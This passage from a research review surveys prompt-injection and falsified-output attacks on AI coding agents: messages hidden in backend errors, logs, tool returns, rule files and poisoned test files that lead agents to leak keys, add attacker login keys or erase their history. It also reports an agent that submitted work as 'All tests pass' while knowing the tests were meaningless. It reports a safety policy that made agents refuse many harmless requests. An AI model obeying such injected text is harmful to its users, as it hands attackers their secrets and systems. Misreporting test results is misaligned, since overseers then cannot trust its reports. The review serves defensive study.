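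The training experiments used three models and covered web search only, although the study also had a code executor. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used successful transcripts, either with accurate results alone or with added examples of resisting false ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used pairs of answers to the same false result and trained models to prefer the one that resisted it. GRPO rewarded correct answers, with accurate search results in half the training examples and false or partly false ones in the other half. The table gives the change in adoption rate, in percentage points, from starting rates of 83.1%, 68.8% and 67.2%:

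| Method | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, accurate results only | −1.2 | +12.1 | −6.1 |
| SFT with examples of resistance | −4.5 | +9.7 | +4.4 |
| DPO | −4.8 | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| GRPO | −2.5 | +2.4 | +0.8 |

No method came close to solving the problem. Only DPO lowered adoption in all three models while largely preserving accuracy, and its effect was statistically clear only for Qwen3-30B. None of the GRPO changes was distinguishable from zero. SFT reduced every model's accuracy with honest search results, by as much as 11 points. Qwen3-30B wrote the example transcripts for all three models, which might partly explain why the other two fared worse. A fourth method, distillation from a teacher model, slightly raised adoption and sharply reduced accuracy.

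GRPO is the method closest to how developers train coding agents, so its failure here is discouraging. But the run used only 452 questions, and distrust may be especially hard to learn in search tasks. If every search result is false and the model doesn't know the answer, rejecting the results still earns no reward. In arithmetic or programming, the model can often reach the right answer another way, so a reward for correct answers could reinforce checking. Yang and colleagues did not test this, because they did not train models on false program output.

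The tests on the code executor included steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's activations while it writes. The direction was the average difference between the model's activations after false results and after accurate ones. At a low strength, Qwen3-30B's adoption rate fell from 58% to 45% and its accuracy with false results rose from 23% to 29%. The same strength lowered Gemma-4-31B's adoption rate from 28% to 25%, but it also lowered its accuracy from 17% to 7%. Both models rejected some false answers without finding the true ones. At the highest strength, Qwen3-30B adopted almost no false results, but it got only 10% of problems right when the tool returned accurate results.

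### Tools that earn trust before they cause harm

*Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRUST-BENCH, a benchmark for malicious tools that behave normally until the agent trusts them. It has 1,970 episodes adapted from existing sets of agent tasks. In each episode, an agent tries a tool three times and then proposes a final call. In malicious episodes, the tool does harm only if the final call meets a hidden condition, such as exporting a document with certain safeguards switched off. Each malicious episode has a harmless counterpart with the same task and interface.

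The benchmark measures how well a defence decides whether to execute or reject the final call. Let AMR be the percentage of malicious calls that it accepts and RNR the percentage of normal calls that it rejects. The score is

max(0, 100 − 2 AMR − 1.5 RNR)

so a defence that accepts or rejects everything scores zero. GPT-5.4, used as a judge without special training, also scored zero: it accepted 22.2% of malicious calls and rejected 80.4% of normal ones. Three other defences accepted everything.

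Yan and colleagues' own defence, VISTA-Guard, counts the warnings, mismatches and other anomalies in the three trials and adds a description of the final call. A language model fine-tuned on such records estimates the risk. The best version accepted 4.2% of malicious calls, rejected 5.0% of normal ones and scored 84.2. On unfamiliar types of tools, VISTA-Guard scored 56.9 and rejected a quarter of normal calls. A much simpler text classifier scored 50.3 on those tools, so part of the benefit comes from training on this kind of data rather than from the language model.

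VISTA-Guard depends on signs in a tool's output that the tool can't be trusted. In one example, a document editor reports inconsistent checksums in two of its three trials. An attacker who controls all of the tool's output could hide these inconsistencies, leaving VISTA-Guard only the final call to judge. When Yan and colleagues gave one version of VISTA-Guard only the final call, it rejected 89% of normal calls. They acknowledge that the benchmark has no adaptive attackers and allows only three trials.

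### How close these tests come to repository work

None of these experiments falsified a test result or compiler error while an agent worked on a real repository. Choi and colleagues came closest, using real coding agents and pull requests, but they forged a view of the code rather than the output of running it. The code executor tests falsified program output, but only for short sums. A coding agent could face a situation close to the airline test if a deployment command reported success without deploying anything. Yan and colleagues' detailed examples, web search and document editing, are less similar to programming.

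Studies of ordinary mistakes suggest how coding agents might respond to a forged test result. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to software in stages, and hidden tests grade each stage. Agents stopped working when their own tests passed, although passing them did little to predict results on the hidden tests. After a failed stage, they did not notice the earlier errors 94.9% of the time. When their own final test failed, they usually dismissed the failure. If agents treat forged results the same way, an attacker would gain more from a false pass than from a false failure, as in the patch example.

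An agent can accept a passing test result that it knows is meaningless. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked on Ansible, a tool for managing servers. The agent noticed that the tests passed only when Python loaded an old installed copy of Ansible instead of the agent's modified code. It submitted its work anyway, with the message "All tests pass."

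## Instructions hidden in test failures, errors and logs

An injected instruction should be easier to catch than a false test result, since the agent only has to notice that its user never asked for the action. This is harder with execution feedback, because error messages legitimately tell people what to do next. For example, a test runner may name a data file that must exist before the tests can run. A user who asks an agent to fix a failing test wants it to follow such advice without asking about each step.

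An agent also can't do its job without reading these messages. It could skip the README and still fix the leap-year bug, but it needs the test failure to know what is wrong. An attacker who controls the failure message therefore reaches the agent just when it is deciding what to do next.

Fu and colleagues call this kind of attack Cross-Boundary Adversarial Runtime Injection, or CARI. It works when an agent lets a component that is trusted to report faults also direct its actions.

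An agent can't separate legitimate instructions from injected ones by looking for commands. "Create the missing test record" is a command, and a backend team may legitimately give it about its own test data. The agent has to know who produced the message and what they are responsible for, but often its only evidence for either is the message itself.

### The same text in three places

Fu and colleagues tested whether an agent's response depends on where it reads an instruction. The agent's task was to repair a failing test against a backend that another team ran. The attacker wanted it to collect information about local user accounts, send an API key (a password for programs) to a server, or change the permissions on a directory. For each aim, they wrote one message and delivered it, identical to the last byte, in three ways:

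- as part of a debugging guide that was in the project before the agent started
- in a log about the current failure, which the agent read but had not triggered
- as the backend's direct response to the agent's own failing request.

The task told the agent to inspect the guide or log, so it read the message in every attempt. Two models ran in mini-swe-agent, a simple research harness, with 15 attempts for each aim and each kind of delivery. The attack succeeded at these rates:

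| Where the agent read the message | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging guide | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Response to its own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Each figure covers 45 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the message in one attempt when it was in the guide and in 44 when the backend returned it. For all three aims, messages from the backend were obeyed more often than those in the guide. Neither model sent the API key when the message was in the guide, but both sent it in 93.3% of attempts when the message came back in response to their request.

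The models were able to reject this text, since they nearly always did so when it appeared in the guide. A safety test that plants instructions only in documents could therefore greatly overstate how safe an agent is when it reads error messages.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of placement. The messages that Fu and colleagues publish contain a claim to come from the test harness and a reference to the failure at hand. Both are plausible in a response from the backend but odd in a guide written beforehand, so some of the gap may come from text that suited one place better than the others. The backend could also repeat its message whenever the agent retried, so agents may have read it more often. A cleaner test would remove the claims about origin, or give each place a message that suits it, as a real attacker would.

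Placement probably still has some effect, given how large the gap is. The experiment can't show whether RL is responsible, because it didn't include pre-RL versions of the models.

### Ten attacks on a to-do list

In the main experiment, every message reached the agent as a response to its own request. Fu and colleagues wrote a small to-do-list application in Python, Go, Java and Rust, and tried ten attacks on five models, with 15 attempts for each combination of language, attack and model. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent completed the attacker's action. In a key theft, for example, the agent had to send a planted fake key to a test server. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 attempts, or 94.8%.

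The attack success rate varied little by programming language, with averages between 94.3% and 95.9%. It was lowest for GPT-5.4-mini, at 86.3%, and highest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 99.0%. The two models specialised for code were no safer than the three general ones. Every agent installed the attacker's package and deleted its own execution history in every attempt. The least successful attack, which asked agents to add a login key for the attacker, still worked in 80.3% of attempts.

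One attack only wasted the victim's money. The backend returned instructions to keep rebuilding and retesting for 100 rounds, and the agent completed all of them in 85.3% of attempts. A normal run used about 6,000 tokens on average, and a successfully attacked run used about 12 million. The harness did not limit the number of steps, and a limit would have contained the cost.

An attacker who controls a running service can also adapt requests to what the agent has already done. In another test, the service first requested basic network information, then more detail after the first answer, and finally a credential. Three models completed all three stages in all 45 attempts. Fu and colleagues also had an agent copy the instruction into a new test file. A new agent ran the file, obeyed the instruction and copied it again, and the chain continued through all five agents they tried.

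These rates come from one small application and older models. Fu and colleagues expect the attack to work on larger projects, but do not claim the rates would stay the same.

The same models followed hidden instructions less often in the two commercial products tested than in mini-swe-agent. GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell from 84.7% in mini-swe-agent to 61.3% in Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 98.0% to 58.7% in Claude Code. Both products blocked every attempt to change permissions or add a login key, but every attempt to make them delete the execution history succeeded.

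The attacks that succeeded least often against the products named explicit commands or sensitive locations. When Fu and colleagues reworded three of these attacks in more general language, without changing what the agent had to do, success rates rose from 0–13.3% to 33.3–73.3%. Part of the products' resistance therefore depended on the wording of the request rather than the action requested.

### Tool descriptions and tool returns

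Xie and colleagues compared two other places an attacker can put an instruction: a tool's description and the text the tool returns. They tested Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. In each case, the user asked for a maze game, and an attacker who operated an external tool wanted the agent to download and run a program.

One version of the attack was contained entirely in the tool's description. In the other, the description persuaded the agent to call the tool, and the tool's output then repeated the instruction. Across 25 combinations of older products and models, the first version succeeded in 10% of attempts on average and the second in 73%. Xie and colleagues suggest that models treat a description as documentation, whereas a tool's output appears at the end of the context and prompts the next action.

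This agrees with the placement experiment but is weaker evidence. The second version of the attack put the instruction in both the description and the return, so the agent read it twice, and the description had prepared the agent for the return. No version used the return alone. CARI comes closer to that case, because the agent contacted the backend for its own task and needed no persuasion to do so.

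Xie and colleagues then repeated the attack on newer versions of most of the products. Four of these ran both older and newer Claude models, so it is possible to separate improvements in the product from improvements in the model. The table gives success rates for the attack with both channels, from 10 attempts per model:

| Product | Old version, Sonnet 4 / Sonnet 4.5 | New version, Sonnet 4 / Sonnet 4.5 | New version, Sonnet 4.6 / Opus 4.7 |
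|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 100% / 100% | 90% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Windsurf | 60% / 90% | 50% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Cursor | 100% / 100% | 10% / 20% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Code | 60% / 70% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The new versions of Cursor and Claude Code were much safer, even with the old models. They give the model only the names of external tools at first, so it doesn't see the malicious tool's persuasive description and has little reason to call the tool. This is a good defence against this attack, but the result doesn't show how the products would handle malicious output from a tool the agent does call, such as the project's own test runner.

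In Cline and Windsurf, the new versions made little difference, but the newer Claude models stopped the attack. Other new models did not stop it, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro it succeeded in all 10 attempts in each of Cline, Windsurf and Trae. Where the attack failed in all 10 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, and an attacker could keep revising the text.

### Rule files

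An instruction in a file can be very effective if agents treat the file as a source of instructions. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested rule files, which tell an agent how to write code for a project and which developers often copy from public collections. Its testing framework, AIShellJack, hid 314 different malicious instructions in such files and recorded which commands Cursor and GitHub Copilot ran.

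Success rates ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 84.1% for Cursor on one of five projects. Both products had permission to run commands without asking. The automatic scoring accepted partial matches between the intended command and the one the agent ran, but it was 99.1% accurate in a manual check of 339 results. The agent carried out the whole malicious action in 89.6% of the successful attacks in that sample.

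The CARI message in a debugging guide succeeded in less than 10% of attempts, although that was also a static file. The studies used different models, attacks and definitions of success, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A debugging guide is also reference material, while a rule file contains instructions for the agent. In the standard test, the user asked the agent to refactor the code according to those rules. The role of a text in the task may therefore matter more than whether it comes from a file or a running service, since backend errors and rule files both have a recognised role in directing the agent's work.

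The way the injected text presented its command also affected success. On a subset of 20 attacks, Liu and colleagues removed parts of the text that justified the command or gave it priority. The number of successful attacks fell to 0 in one variant and 1 in another. Changing the user's request made little difference, and 15 to 19 attacks succeeded with each of five requests. This may be because the agents found and read the rule file whether or not the user mentioned it.

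### When running the tests is the attack

The user's request matters much more when the attacker hides malicious code, rather than instructions, in a repository. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues measured this in *Beyond the Payload* with a benchmark called CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos). They added such code to 20 real projects, in test files or in the configuration files that control installation. If the agent ran the code, the code sent a planted secret to a server that stood in for the attacker's.

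Codex with GPT-5.4 worked on four kinds of task, with about 480 runs of each:

| Task | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

Running the tests also had the highest success rate with GPT-5.5, in the OpenCode harness, and in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, although Claude Code was more resistant overall.

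One reason for the difference is that an agent that has to run the whole test suite is likely to run the malicious file, while one that is fixing a bug may run only a few relevant tests. This doesn't explain everything, because the agent's warning rate also differed among runs in which it opened a malicious file. It warned the user in 35.7% of these runs when installing a project and 11.3% when running tests. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents inspect configuration files before using them, but regard test files as something to execute. The comparison changes both the task and the type of file, so it can't separate their effects.

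In these attacks, the agent runs the tests as its user asked, so comparing its actions with the request would reveal nothing wrong. The agent has to notice what the code does before running it.

The results also complicate the advice to check more, because extra test runs help an agent catch its own mistakes but give the attacker more opportunities in a poisoned repository. Very short requests lowered the odds of a successful attack by about 29%. Zhu and colleagues offer two conflicting explanations: that the agent explored the project more thoroughly and found the malicious code, or that it did less and never ran it. Their worked example supports the second. Given a full request, the agent ran six test commands and triggered the attack, but after a short request it ran two and missed the malicious file.

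### Agentjacking

In June 2026, Tenet Security disclosed an attack of this kind on Sentry, a widely used service that collects error reports from running software so that developers can find and fix faults. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how an attacker can send Sentry a false report whose text looks like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, because the key for submitting reports is public by design.

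When a developer asks the agent to fix the unresolved errors in Sentry, the agent fetches the reports, including the false one, through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. It then runs the attacker's command with the developer's permissions. Tenet reported an 85% success rate across agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

In this case, even strangers could submit error reports, because Sentry has to accept them from any copy of a customer's website. Sentry therefore can't easily tell a visitor's real crash from an invented one. An agent might reasonably trust Sentry's own guidance, but the attacker's text arrived in the same response with the same formatting.

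Tenet also found 2,388 organisations whose keys accepted false reports. These are only possible targets, since the attack also requires an agent that reads Sentry and can run commands. Tenet specialises in securing AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the success rate is similar to that in the CARI experiments.

According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Instead, it added a filter that blocks one string from the attack. An attacker can get around this filter by changing the text, much as the reworded CARI messages got past Codex and Claude Code. Sentry could mark which parts of a response came from outside, but the agent or its harness would still have to act on the mark.

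### Warnings, policies and refusals

Telling the agent to be careful is the simplest defence, but it doesn't work well. The agents Tenet attacked ran the attacker's command even when told to ignore untrusted data. In CIPR, security rules made agents warn their users more often but did not clearly reduce successful attacks. The warning often came after the malicious code had run.

Fu and colleagues measured the drawbacks of adding stronger instructions to the system prompt. They tested a general warning that tool output might contain unsafe instructions, and a detailed policy that prohibited reading secrets, sending out local information, changing permissions and several other actions. They paired each attack with a harmless request that arrived through the same failing test and required a similar action, such as deleting old cache files instead of the agent's execution history.

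| Added instruction | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 100% |
| General warning | GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| Detailed policy | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| Detailed policy | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The policy stopped most attacks but also a lot of useful work. If one request in 1,000 were malicious, replacing the warning with the policy would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 refuse about 440 harmless requests for every attack it prevented. That could be worthwhile where an attack would be disastrous, but most developers would probably switch the policy off.

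The policy was also unreliable for identifying dangerous requests. Under it, GPT-5.4-mini refused to delete the old cache files in all 15 attempts, but deleted the execution history in 8 of 15. The policy worked perfectly against the attack that called for 100 retries, because a long fixed series of retries is unusual and the harmless version needed only one rebuild. Fu and colleagues knew all ten attacks when they wrote the policy, so it would probably do worse against new ones.

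Some of the refusals may have been correct. One harmless request, placed in a failing test, was to add a deployment key to the list of keys that can log in. Under Fu and colleagues' distinction, a message from another team's backend does not authorize that change, even if the key is genuine. An agent that applied the distinction would refuse or ask its user, and the experiment would count this as a loss of useful work. A good policy may therefore lose less useful work than the table suggests.

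Having a second model check each command helps only if the main model cannot override its verdict. In one of Xie and colleagues' attacks on Claude Code, a smaller model received the proposed command without the attacker's explanation and correctly flagged it. The main model, which had received the explanation, treated the warning as a false alarm and ran the command. Two scanners that inspect tools for suspicious patterns detected the attack in all six products, though Xie and colleagues had not tried to hide it from them.

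Defences outside the model can limit the damage even when an agent believes the attacker, but they restrict what the agent can do. CaMeL, which Zhu and colleagues recommend as a starting point, separates the data an agent reads from the control flow that determines its next action. This is difficult to apply strictly to debugging, where the next action has to depend on the error message. Fu and colleagues propose recording which team's component produced each message and blocking sensitive actions outside that team's authority. They did not build or test this, and it would require reliable records of where messages came from and a layer that checks every action. Limiting permissions is simpler. An agent without credentials or network access can't send secrets to an attacker, but it also can't deploy software or download a missing package. A list of permitted commands can block unusual ones,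 but it would normally include the project's test command, which is enough to trigger the attack in CIPR. Asking a person to approve each risky action takes time and depends on that person noticing the problem. Zhu and colleagues warn that checking every action would slow agents down, though they don't measure the delay. They suggest light checks for ordinary edits and a stricter review of test and configuration files before they run.

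## Whether reinforcement learning causes the weakness

The agents in the last two sections had finished training before anyone attacked them, so we can't tell from their high attack success rates where the weakness came from. In the placement experiment, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always obeyed a message when a backend returned it, but almost never when it appeared in a debugging guide. The model may have learned during RL to act on whatever a failing request returns. But its pretraining text probably also included many examples of programmers following instructions in error messages. Or the message may have sounded more like an order when it arrived as a reply.

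### Three explanations

RL may teach agents to rely on test output, because acting on accurate output earns reward in training and doubting it doesn't. If this is the cause, attacks should succeed more often as RL proceeds, mostly through the channels the agent depended on in training. The increase should be smaller if some of the training output was false.

Another possible explanation is that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning cause the weakness before RL begins. A model learns from human text that tools are usually right, and it learns from fine-tuning to do as it is told. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) offers some support, since it found that models that did the user's task better also obeyed injected instructions more often. But those models were small or old, and larger comparisons of newer models don't show the same pattern.

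The last possible explanation is role confusion, in which the model can't tell information from instructions, regardless of how much it trusts its tools. If so, an attack should work if its text sounds like the user, whichever channel it comes through.

| Explanation | Attack success when RL begins | Change during RL on honest feedback | What attack success depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reliance | Lower | Rises | Whether the agent relied on the channel in training |
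| Earlier training | Already high | Little | Habits from human text and fine-tuning |
| Role confusion | High if the confusion is already there | Depends on whether RL changes how the model identifies speakers | Whether the text sounds like the user |

All three could be partly right, and the answer could differ between falsified returns and injected instructions.

### Evidence for role confusion

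Harnesses mark each piece of text with a role, such as user or tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained linear probes on models' activations to find out whether models use these markers. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles: system, user, the model's reasoning, its answers, and tool output. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

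They then wrapped real user messages in tool markers. In four models, the probes gave this text an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, and at most 20% of being tool output. A model that relied on the markers would have represented it as tool output.

This measure also predicted whether attacks would work. Ye and colleagues placed the same command in web pages with 212 different framings and ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts when the probe rated the command least like user text, and in 70% when it rated the command most like user text. The relationship held even among framings that claimed the same role.

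Role confusion is a much better explanation for why models follow injected instructions than for why they believe falsified tool returns. A model could correctly identify "42 passed" as tool output and still believe it. In the code executor experiment, Yang, Song and colleagues found that models adopted a false number far more often when it came from the tool than when it came from the user. If models had mistaken the tool's output for the user's words, the two rates should have been similar, though the two conditions also differed in other ways.

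The results of the placement experiment are also hard to explain by wording alone, since the message was identical in all three places. The text around the message may still have affected which role the model assigned to it. Ye and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results don't show whether role confusion begins in pretraining, fine-tuning or RL.

### RL-trained models that ignore their tools

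*When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that RL-trained models often side with their own reasoning when it conflicts with a tool's output, which suggests that RL does not simply teach models to believe their tools. The study covered open mathematics models trained with RL to use a Python interpreter, and used a language model to check more than 32,000 attempts for conflicts between the reasoning and the program's output.

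Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers involved a conflict between the model's reasoning and the program's output. In more than half of these conflicts, the model's final answer followed its reasoning. In one problem, the model reasoned its way to 18, the program correctly printed 17, and the model answered 18. Xu and colleagues call this error "Tool Ignored". It accounted for at least 15% of errors for each of the four models on each of the four problem sets.

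They also tried a remedy that uses the model's confidence in the code it has just written. For each token of code, they took the probability of the model's most likely choice, and combined these as a geometric mean:

*C* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If *C* was above a threshold, an added message told the model to accept the program's output. Otherwise, the message told it to think again. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points in eight models, including versions of ToRL and ReTool. RL had taught these models to run code but not to make full use of the results.

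These findings count against the idea that RL produces blanket trust. They don't show that such models would resist false output, because the interpreter's output was genuine and the 15% is a share of errors, not of cases where the output conflicted with the model's reasoning. A model could accept correct output in 90% of such conflicts and still have a similar share. For example, if it ignored the output in 10 of 100 conflicts and made 60 errors in total, the ignored results would account for 17% of its errors.

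A model that is bad at judging which results to trust can both ignore correct results and accept false ones. Xu and colleagues' remedy could make this worse under attack, because confidence in the code is not evidence that the interpreter's output is genuine. They also did not test the same models before RL, so it is unknown whether RL increased or decreased the models' trust in the results.

### The same models before and after RL

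In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL. They trained instruction-tuned models of four sizes, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, with PPO or GRPO to answer factual questions by searching. They rewarded correct answers in the right format. They then gave the models harmful requests from existing safety tests and had another language model score the safety of each search query.

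Without any interference, the RL-trained models refused about as often as the original models. They differed when a short prompt or a prewritten opening to their response made them search before they could refuse. The RL-trained models then made a series of harmful searches, while the originals more often searched for something safe, such as the legal consequences of a crime. RL lowered the safety score for searches by up to 68.6% in Qwen models and 69.6% in Llama models.

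Across checkpoints saved over 200 training steps, question-answering improved while search safety fell, and the activations at the start of a search moved steadily in a direction associated with harmful queries. When Yang, Padarha and colleagues changed the reward to penalize movement in that direction, search safety returned to its original level with little loss of accuracy. A penalty based on a random direction had no such benefit. The model could therefore learn to search without losing its earlier safety training.

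The results from Yang, Padarha and colleagues are good evidence that RL on a harmless task can weaken safety training without anyone noticing in ordinary use. They aren't evidence about prompt injection, because the harmful request came from the user and the search results contained no attack. The likely mechanism also differs, because RL rewarded search queries that closely matched the question. Such queries help answer trivia but are dangerous when the question is harmful. The study leaves open whether training with code execution has a similar effect.

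In a closer test, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*) used RL to train three models in OpenClaw, a personal assistant that handles files, email and chat. In each training conversation, a simulated user asked the agent to read some text and complete the task written in it, then thanked the agent if it did. A copy of the original model turned these reactions and the results of tool calls into rewards.

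In the test, the user asked only for a report or summary of some new text, to which a third party had added a similar task. The tasks were ordinary actions, such as creating a file or adding a colleague to a chat channel. The table gives average attack success over five kinds of task:

| Model | Before this RL | After 64 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.2% | 18.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.2% | 46.5% |
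| Inkling-Small | 3.0% | 6.0% |

The effect varied by model and task. Attack success rose in 8 of the 15 combinations. Qwen3.8-27B's rate rose from 0% to 77.5% when the added task was to send a chat message, but stayed at 0% on two other tasks. On one file task, GPT-OSS-120B's rate jumped from 27.5% after 24 training updates to 75.0% after 32. Over those eight updates, the agent began to obey the added instruction in 19 of the 40 test documents and didn't stop obeying it in any.

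After RL, GPT-OSS-120B also no longer distinguished between a task its user wanted and one that only appeared in the text. On the training documents for the same file task, the original model carried out the written task in 64.7% of conversations when the user asked it to and 8.8% when the user didn't. Both rates rose to 100% after RL.

Wang and colleagues investigated the cause with a learning method that, unlike reinforcement learning, leaves the model's weights fixed. A second language model reads the agent's past conversations and writes notes that the agent receives in later ones. After 12 conversations in which the user approved of the agent carrying out the written task, Qwen3.8-27B's attack success on one task rose from 0% to 35.8%. Adding 12 conversations about documents that contained no task made almost no difference. But when the added documents did contain a task and the user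 approved of the agent leaving it alone, attack success fell to 5.8%, so the agent needed examples in which obeying the text was wrong.

Ordinary RL for coding agents has a similar gap. If following a suggestion in an error message nearly always helps, training contains few examples where doing so is wrong. But the two kinds of training differ in ways that probably matter. In every training conversation in the experiment, the user explicitly told the assistant to obey the text, and the assistant was rewarded for obeying. A coding agent is rewarded for passing hidden tests and may only occasionally read a suggestion. The experiment therefore shows that RL can create this weakness, but not that RL on execution feedback usually does.

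Later training doesn't always erode earlier safety training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), agents kept their safety gains when further training made them more helpful, although the study used a broad definition of safety and didn't test injection. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) used RL to address the problem directly, by training models to give some instructions priority over others. The effect of RL seems to depend heavily on what it rewards and which mistakes the model can make in training.

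### Comparisons across models

If RL were the main cause of the weakness, models trained with more RL should generally be easier to attack. Developers rarely publish how much RL they used, so comparisons across models test this only indirectly.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison, a public competition in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final message didn't reveal this to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are shares of all attempts, including first guesses by beginners, so they aren't comparable with rates for a fixed set of prepared attacks.

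Robustness varied more with a model's family and training recipe than with its general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but attacks on them succeeded 8.5% and 4.8% of the time, respectively. Across models, the correlation between GPQA scores and attack success was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were more robust.

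Attacks succeeded least often against coding agents, at 2.51%, compared with 4.82% for agents that used other tools and 3.13% for agents that operated a graphical interface. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that this is because the coding scenarios resembled the models' safety training. The attacks came from sources like code comments, configuration files and pull request descriptions, so the low rate is weak evidence about how agents respond to test output.

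The competition also provides some evidence that the models share a weakness. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where 44% to 81% of them worked, depending on the model. The models came from different developers with different training recipes, so the weakness is unlikely to come from something specific to one developer's RL. But the developers may all use similar RL, pretraining text and ways of marking roles, so a shared weakness is compatible with all three explanations.

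*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used prepared attacks in longer tasks, such as fixing bugs and deploying software. It tested 19 models in one harness, with instructions hidden in files, terminal output and other channels. The average attack success rate over 26,220 runs without defences was 19.6%, and most models fell between 8% and 34%. The lowest rate, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because a spending limit cut its runs short.

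Two of the models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, came out before RLEF. They obeyed the attacks in 16.8% and 22.0% of runs, close to the average. This suggests that a model can have the weakness without extensive RL on execution feedback. Limited skill may have kept GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate down, since it completed only 17.5% of its users' tasks without an attack.

Newer models weren't consistently safer or less safe. GPT-5 followed the injected instruction in 26.3% of runs, often treating it as a step it had to complete before the user's task. The later GPT-5.4 followed it in 12.6%. As in the competition, general ability was only weakly related to attack success.

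Nguyen and colleagues also found that models taking more steps on ordinary tasks tended to be more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.50. RL can lengthen rollouts, as it did in LEGO-RL, so it might make agents easier to attack by giving them more to read. But among runs of the same model, length and attack success were almost uncorrelated, so some other difference between the models may explain the pattern.

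Cross-model comparisons can provide little more evidence, because the models differ in data, size, fine-tuning and RL all at once. INFUSE includes one better-controlled comparison, between Llama models and Meta-SecAlign, versions of those models with extra training against prompt injection. With the extra training, attack success fell from 25.8% to 11.5% for the smaller model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the larger one. Later training can therefore change attack success substantially, even when the original weakness came from pretraining.

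### An experiment that would settle the question

No published study appears to have tested an open model for prompt injection after each stage of its training. The models needed for a first test are already public. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They include the base model, two series that go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RL, and six versions with RL applied directly to the base model, two of them on programming problems.

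Running the same injection tests on these checkpoints would show which training stages change how often attacks succeed. It wouldn't fully test learned reliance, which concerns models that read execution feedback during their rollouts. Rewarding correct code doesn't guarantee that these checkpoints read such feedback in training.

A more decisive experiment would start with one base model, fine-tuned just enough to use a harness. Researchers would train it by RL on coding tasks with accurate feedback and save checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they would place identical text in test output, a log, a README and the output of an unrelated tool. Some texts would contain a harmless but unwanted instruction, and others a false statement. None should be attributed to a particular source, because an attribution would fit some channels better than others.

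Each checkpoint should continue from the same recorded history, with the attack text as the latest observation. Otherwise, a checkpoint that runs more tests would read the attack more often. The harness should also stay the same. When Nguyen and colleagues took 456 successful attacks and repeated them in Claude Code or Codex with the same models, only 22.4% worked again.

Let *A* be the attack success rate in a channel. The effect that learned reliance predicts is

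(*A*_test after RL − *A*_test before RL) − (*A*_README after RL − *A*_README before RL)

If attack success rises after RL from 30% to 60% in test output and from 10% to 15% in a README, the increase is 25 percentage points larger in test output. An equal increase in both channels would suggest that RL had made the model more obedient in general, or better at carrying out instructions.

The researchers should also have the user request the same action, to separate a checkpoint's tendency to follow injected requests from its ability to carry them out. A checkpoint that can't create a file when its user asks will also fail to create one in response to an injected request, but that failure isn't evidence of robustness. For falsified tool returns, they should use questions that the checkpoint can answer correctly without the tool, as Yang, Song and colleagues did for their override rate.

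A control run with the same tasks and rewards but no execution feedback, like the one Gehring and colleagues did in part of RLEF, would help identify the cause. If attack success rose just as much, reading accurate feedback during training couldn't be the reason.

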